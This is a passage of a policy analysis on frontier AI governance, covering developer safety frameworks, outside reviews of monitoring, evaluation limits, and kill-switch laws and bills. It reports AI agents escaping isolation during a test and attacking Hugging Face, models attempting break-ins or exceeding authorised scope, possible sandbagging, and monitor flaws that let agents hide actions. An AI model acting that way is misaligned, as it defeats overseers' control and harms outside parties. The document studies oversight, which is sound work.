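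The policy replaces the old pledge with public goals and reporting. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will publish its progress on a safety roadmap and a Risk Report every three to six months. Falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company, but the goals are not hard commitments. Some have also been easy to meet. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which shows effort but does not by itself make a model's weights harder to steal. In April, Anthropic announced that it had achieved this goal and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

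Supporters of judgement can point out that the worst incident of 2026 began during a test, not with a release or with a model crossing a published threshold. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, and had not covered all training and use of models with tools. A strict threshold would not have corrected that. However, OpenAI had settled the wording of its Critical cyber threshold in April 2025, so by August 2026 it could not easily argue that Astra's abilities were acceptable. The fixed part of its framework worked fairly well. Most of the discretion lay in deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

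Developers could therefore fix the procedure and leave room to improve the safeguards. They might commit to having an outside reviewer test the safeguards before release, treating a missing result as a failure, and not loosening the rules while a model is under review. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, while Astra was still under review. The announced changes were meant to make the framework stricter, but a company under pressure could use the same freedom to loosen its rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced RL run, and describes its guidelines as a first version.

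### When the developer grades itself

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and approved the release. It gave Astra a rating that delayed its own product, which is evidence that companies do not always rate themselves leniently. Its judgement of the safeguards deserves more doubt than its capability rating, because a high rating can attract customers, whereas finding the safeguards inadequate would prevent a sale.

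Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They also found a way Codex agents might bypass their restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

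The review also had limits. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI had finished Astra's safeguards. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that they had not verified the fixes.

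OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, expands the arrangement to four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and sets rules for publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These arrangements make it harder to hide a weakness, but they would be stronger if a reviewer could also delay a release.

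### Tests that are too easy or too obvious

A perfect score on ExploitBench shows that Astra can do everything the test measures, but a model twice as capable would also score 100 per cent. The newer test has only 20 flaws, too few to detect modest differences. A model that can exploit half of all such flaws would succeed on between 6 and 14 of them about 96 per cent of the time. The expert-led tests went further, although they take longer and depend on who performs them. OpenAI's framework also has no threshold above Critical, so Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating even though OpenAI built one of them specifically to attack software. The framework will need finer distinctions if its ratings are to determine the safeguards for future models.

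A model might also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's framework uses the term *sandbagging* when a model performs differently in an evaluation than in real conditions, and requires either a method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so it cannot have underperformed much on that test. Detection is a greater concern in tests of behaviour, where a model that detects the test may follow rules it would otherwise break.

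One such test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, and gave models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's post does not state how many tests it ran. Even if Astra had made no attempt in a hundred tests, its true rate could still be 3 per cent. Astra might also have held back because it identified the opportunity as a possible trap.

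A further reason for caution is that Astra's good results were a poor guide to its successor's behaviour. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. Weeks later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably done so in internal tests. The gate worked in this case, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back.

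### Apollo's alternative: judge the system in its setting

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has proposed examining more than the model's capability. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo argue that a system's effects also depend on where people deploy it and on its *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. An internet connection is an affordance, and so is a password. They distinguish three sets of capabilities:

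- *Absolute capabilities*: what the system could do with any affordances whatever.
- *Contextual capabilities*: what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities*: what it can do now, plus what it could eventually do by using its present affordances to gain others.

A capability threshold mainly concerns the first set. A table of permissions, like the utility's, limits the second. The third is the most useful for finding gaps. A reviewer can start with the affordances the developer has granted, add any that the system could obtain with them, and repeat until nothing new appears. In September, OpenAI had not given its research model internet access, but the DNS error made the internet reachable.

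OpenAI's newer procedure has moved in this direction by requiring a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. Each review considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI relies more on isolation during research, when it is less sure how a model will behave. Once employees are using the model, they can give it wider access, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring.

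This approach reduces two of the problems with thresholds. A developer can withhold internet access without knowing exactly how capable a model is, so it matters less if a test has reached its ceiling. A closed network connection also stays closed even if the model has only pretended to behave well. Self-grading remains a problem because somebody still has to decide which affordances are acceptable, but an outside reviewer can verify a network connection more easily than a claim about a model's intentions.

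Restricting what a model can reach cannot replace capability tests. The agents that attacked OpenAI's research systems found ways out that the engineers had not known about, so a more skilled model can reach more, and a reviewer who underestimates its skill will miss some of the routes open to it. The restrictions also end if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model with any tools and access they choose. A developer therefore still has to estimate what a model could do without restrictions before deciding how securely to store its weights.

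## Who may order a stop, and what does the law require?

At the utility, an analyst may stop the agent, and the vendor can withdraw the model behind it. The law is much less settled on whether a government may order either of them to do so. A few rules already bind companies and armed forces, but the main European duty applies only from December 2027. "Kill switch" powers exist mostly in bills and recommendations.

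### Rules in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, gives AI companies and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General enforce civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025), but it does not let the state shut a model down.

The US federal government has already stopped AI models using a law meant for something else. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu is promoting a replacement, so he has a reason to stress the awkwardness. Still, an export law is a poor basis for deciding when a dangerous model should stop or restart.

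Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. This power applies to the European market, so it would not stop the same model from running elsewhere.

The US Department of Defense sets its rule for weapons with autonomous functions in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. Such a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, if a commander sends a drone to search a five-kilometre square for enemy radar for 30 minutes, the drone must break off or ask for an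 extension when the time runs out. If enemy jamming prevents it from asking, it must break off.

After a weapon changes, the directive also requires new tests to check that its critical safety features still work. A weapon that needed approval from senior officials needs it again if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. The countermeasures criterion would suit the utility's own gate too. The directive is department policy, not an act of Congress, so the department can rewrite it. Its deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

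### Article 14: a stop duty that does not apply yet

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for a stop button. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Under a separate article, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

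The words "in a safe state" rule out a switch that halts a system halfway through a dangerous operation. But Article 14 sets no time limit for the stop and qualifies the overseers' abilities with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might therefore argue that it had complied even if the stop took ten minutes and the override window was two. The problem would have to be found through the testing and risk management that the Act separately requires.

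The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as safety components of electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The utility's cybersecurity agent may not have to comply either, but a system that balanced the load on the grid probably would.

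TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, cites Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks continuously. The piece correctly notes that Article 55 mentions no "red button", but Article 14, which covers different systems, does name a stop button.

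### Official guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the relays in a substation. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, plan for the AI system to fail, and make sure they can bypass it without interrupting critical work. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to run the plant by hand.

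In 2026 CISA and its partners published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which recommends starting with low-risk tasks, granting narrow permissions, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance in August. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the centre warns that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models.

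None of this guidance is binding. It could matter in court if an operator had to explain why it ignored advice from its own government, but an agency cannot use it to order a stop.

Organisations can test their stops without waiting for a law. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which staff order agents to stop and then check that the agents have no access left and are doing nothing. The agents should work as a team during the drill, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do together.

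### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 that would give the federal government a stop power of its own. The text that Lieu published of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would cover a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that contains one.
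- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. It would therefore cover the utility's vendor if the vendor is large enough, but not the utility, which does not offer the agent to anyone else.

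The computing test depends on prices. If one AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent, a developer reaches $100 million after about 33 million chip-hours, or 139 days on 10,000 chips. If the price then halves, the same work costs $50 million. The text refers to the "prevailing market price" without giving a date, so a system might drop out of coverage as computing gets cheaper. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would have to update the definitions every year and could correct this.

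Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the companies would carry out any order themselves, and the government would have no switch of its own.

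Lieu's office also presents the bill as requiring companies to be able to throttle a system, meaning slow it down. The text is weaker. When writing the rules, the secretary must *consider* requiring a set of graduated measures, which are:

- slowing the system's output, or limiting users' access or its computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
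- moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could still require only the four basic abilities after weighing all these factors.

An emergency order requires a finding that a *covered incident* has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
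2. Unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights.

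Only the second kind requires any damage. On a literal reading, an agent that deletes a company's database against instructions could count as a loss of control if deleting the database is "high-stakes". Most of the protection against overreaction comes from the requirement that the secretary's response be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify affected users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Government auditors check the company's compliance afterwards.

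The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. The secretary has five days to decide, and failing to respond counts as a refusal. A company that petitions at the last moment could therefore wait a week for its first answer. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The text sets no end date for an order and does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

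Civil penalties run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The $20 million penalty would cost a company that earns the minimum $500 million a year from its model about 15 days' revenue for each day of defiance, but one that earns $50 billion would lose only about 15 per cent of its daily revenue. The largest companies might tolerate that for a short time, but the secretary can also ask the Attorney General to take them to court.

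Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in December's lame-duck session, the final weeks before newly elected members take their seats. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a member must reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, since he joins the House Democratic leadership that month.

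### Would the bill have covered the July breach?

Lieu's announcement presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but the published text excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack grew out of an internal OpenAI test.

| Condition in the bill | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells access to a large AI system | OpenAI sells access to several | Very probably |
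| The system involved cost over $100 million in computing | It was among the most capable of 2026 | Probably |
| It pursued an unintended goal or got round its controls | Agents escaped isolation and attacked another company | Yes |
| This happened outside structured testing | The agents were still working on test tasks | Doubtful |

The best argument for coverage is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the agents had left that environment. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that everything the agents did while attempting their tasks was part of one structured test. On the present wording, OpenAI would probably have the better case.

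Broadband Breakfast gives a further reason for doubt: the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers systems offered to others. This reason is less convincing because the bill defines a covered system only by computing cost, and the condition about offering it to others appears in the definition of a covered company. OpenAI could qualify as a covered company through its released models, and the unreleased one could then count as another covered system. A court might still read the two definitions together and apply the bill only if the company offered others the same system that caused the incident.

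The mismatch may be explained by the text's date of 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The exclusion is also sensible, because researchers deliberately test whether models resist shutdown, and a developer that had to report every successful test as an emergency would have a reason to run fewer. Congress could keep that protection and close the gap by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

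Coverage might still have made little difference. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. Counting from that day, a report would have been due by 4 August, but the company had already found and shut down the last version of the model on 29 July.

### The rival federal bills

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a stop. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore act before an incident, and the power would cover development as well as use. It might have applied to OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July, if officials had known enough to see the risk.

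The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). WLRN also lists a planned bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban "superintelligence" permanently, and a bill that would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a Senate bill, announced in September, that includes an "emergency button".

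The main dispute is over how much states may regulate. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, but a state that could not require reports or audits would have trouble knowing when to order a shutdown. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws. A week later, she had not released the revised text. Lieu would oppose any bill that prevented states from going further than federal law.

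### California's proposals

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly and to hire an outside auditor every year, according to LegiPlex's summary. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom revived the idea on 18 September 2026. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called for recommendations on a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continuously checking that it works.

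The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, which Newsom released on 18 November. It recommends that officials be able to order an immediate stop. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat and lift the order once the danger passes. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters describes the power as a backup for when a company refuses to contain its own system.

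| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When officials may act | After a covered incident | When a catastrophe or loss of control threatens |
| Evidence that the stop works | Audit after an order | Developers demonstrate it beforehand |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| First way to challenge an order | Petition to the secretary who issued it, or an appeals court | A court, which can suspend the order |
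| End of the order | Not specified | When the imminent danger has passed |

California's design is better in most of these respects. The demonstration matters most, because a company that had never used its shutdown procedure might discover only in an emergency that a backup copy of the model was still running. The federal bill requires companies to maintain the ability to stop. It does not require regular drills, but CISA could add them when it writes the rules.

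The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, which it defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Under that definition, a company might escape the cap by having one engineer approve each step, even if the engineer approved everything. The report also recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which is harder to disguise. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, then encouraging companies that pass them to move resources to safer work. They are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm.

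The recommendations are not law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. Newsom's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying the organisations that would check developers' shutdown procedures.

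### The objections

**Services that depend on the model would fail.** A hospital or a bank may rely on a model without knowing which one its software uses. TechRadar's article argues that a shutdown could do more damage than the incident. The graduated measures partly address this problem. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, a full shutdown would cost customers $500 million, and suspending one suspicious account would cost $10,000. By the earlier cost rule, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real is above 4.8 per cent. The suspension is worthwhile at a chance of one in a million, if it would also prevent the disaster.

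The federal bill might require the vendor to have a backup ready, but it does not require this of the vendor's customers, who might receive no warning before the model stops. The utility should therefore treat a government order like any other sudden failure of its supplier, and keep its scripted isolations ready for either.

**A company can switch off the computers it controls, but not copies of the model on other people's machines.** TechRadar reports that the British government made a similar argument when it rejected Lord Clement-Jones's kill-switch amendment, saying that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. The same limit applies to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that only published weights might not fall under the federal bill, which covers hosted services and "similar" mechanisms.

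A stop power is useful for models that run only on their developer's systems, but it cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Any control on open weights therefore has to come before publication. An order to preserve the weights after an incident leaves a copy that somebody could steal, so the government would need to specify how securely the company must store it.

**Officials could misuse the power.** A government might threaten to shut down a company that had criticised it or refused it a contract. Fist and colleagues warn against creating regulatory powers that are likely to be misused. An outsider could also exploit the power by staging an incident that leads officials to stop a model at a critical moment. The federal bill requires consultation, a report to Congress and access to a court. These safeguards are useful but slow, and the bill also exempts companies' non-public submissions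 from freedom-of-information laws. A better rule would make each order expire after, say, seven days unless a judge renewed it. The government could still act within minutes, but it would have to go to court to keep the order in force.

**The legal minimum could become the norm.** A company that now stops a model within seconds might decide that "as soon as practicable" allows it an hour, and one that reports incidents the next day might start taking the full 15 days. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by tightening the rules as practice improves, which the federal bill's annual rulemaking would allow. They can also leave room for stricter state laws, as Lieu and Newsom want. Even a weak legal minimum would bind companies more reliably than voluntary commitments, which they can withdraw when the commitments become burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.
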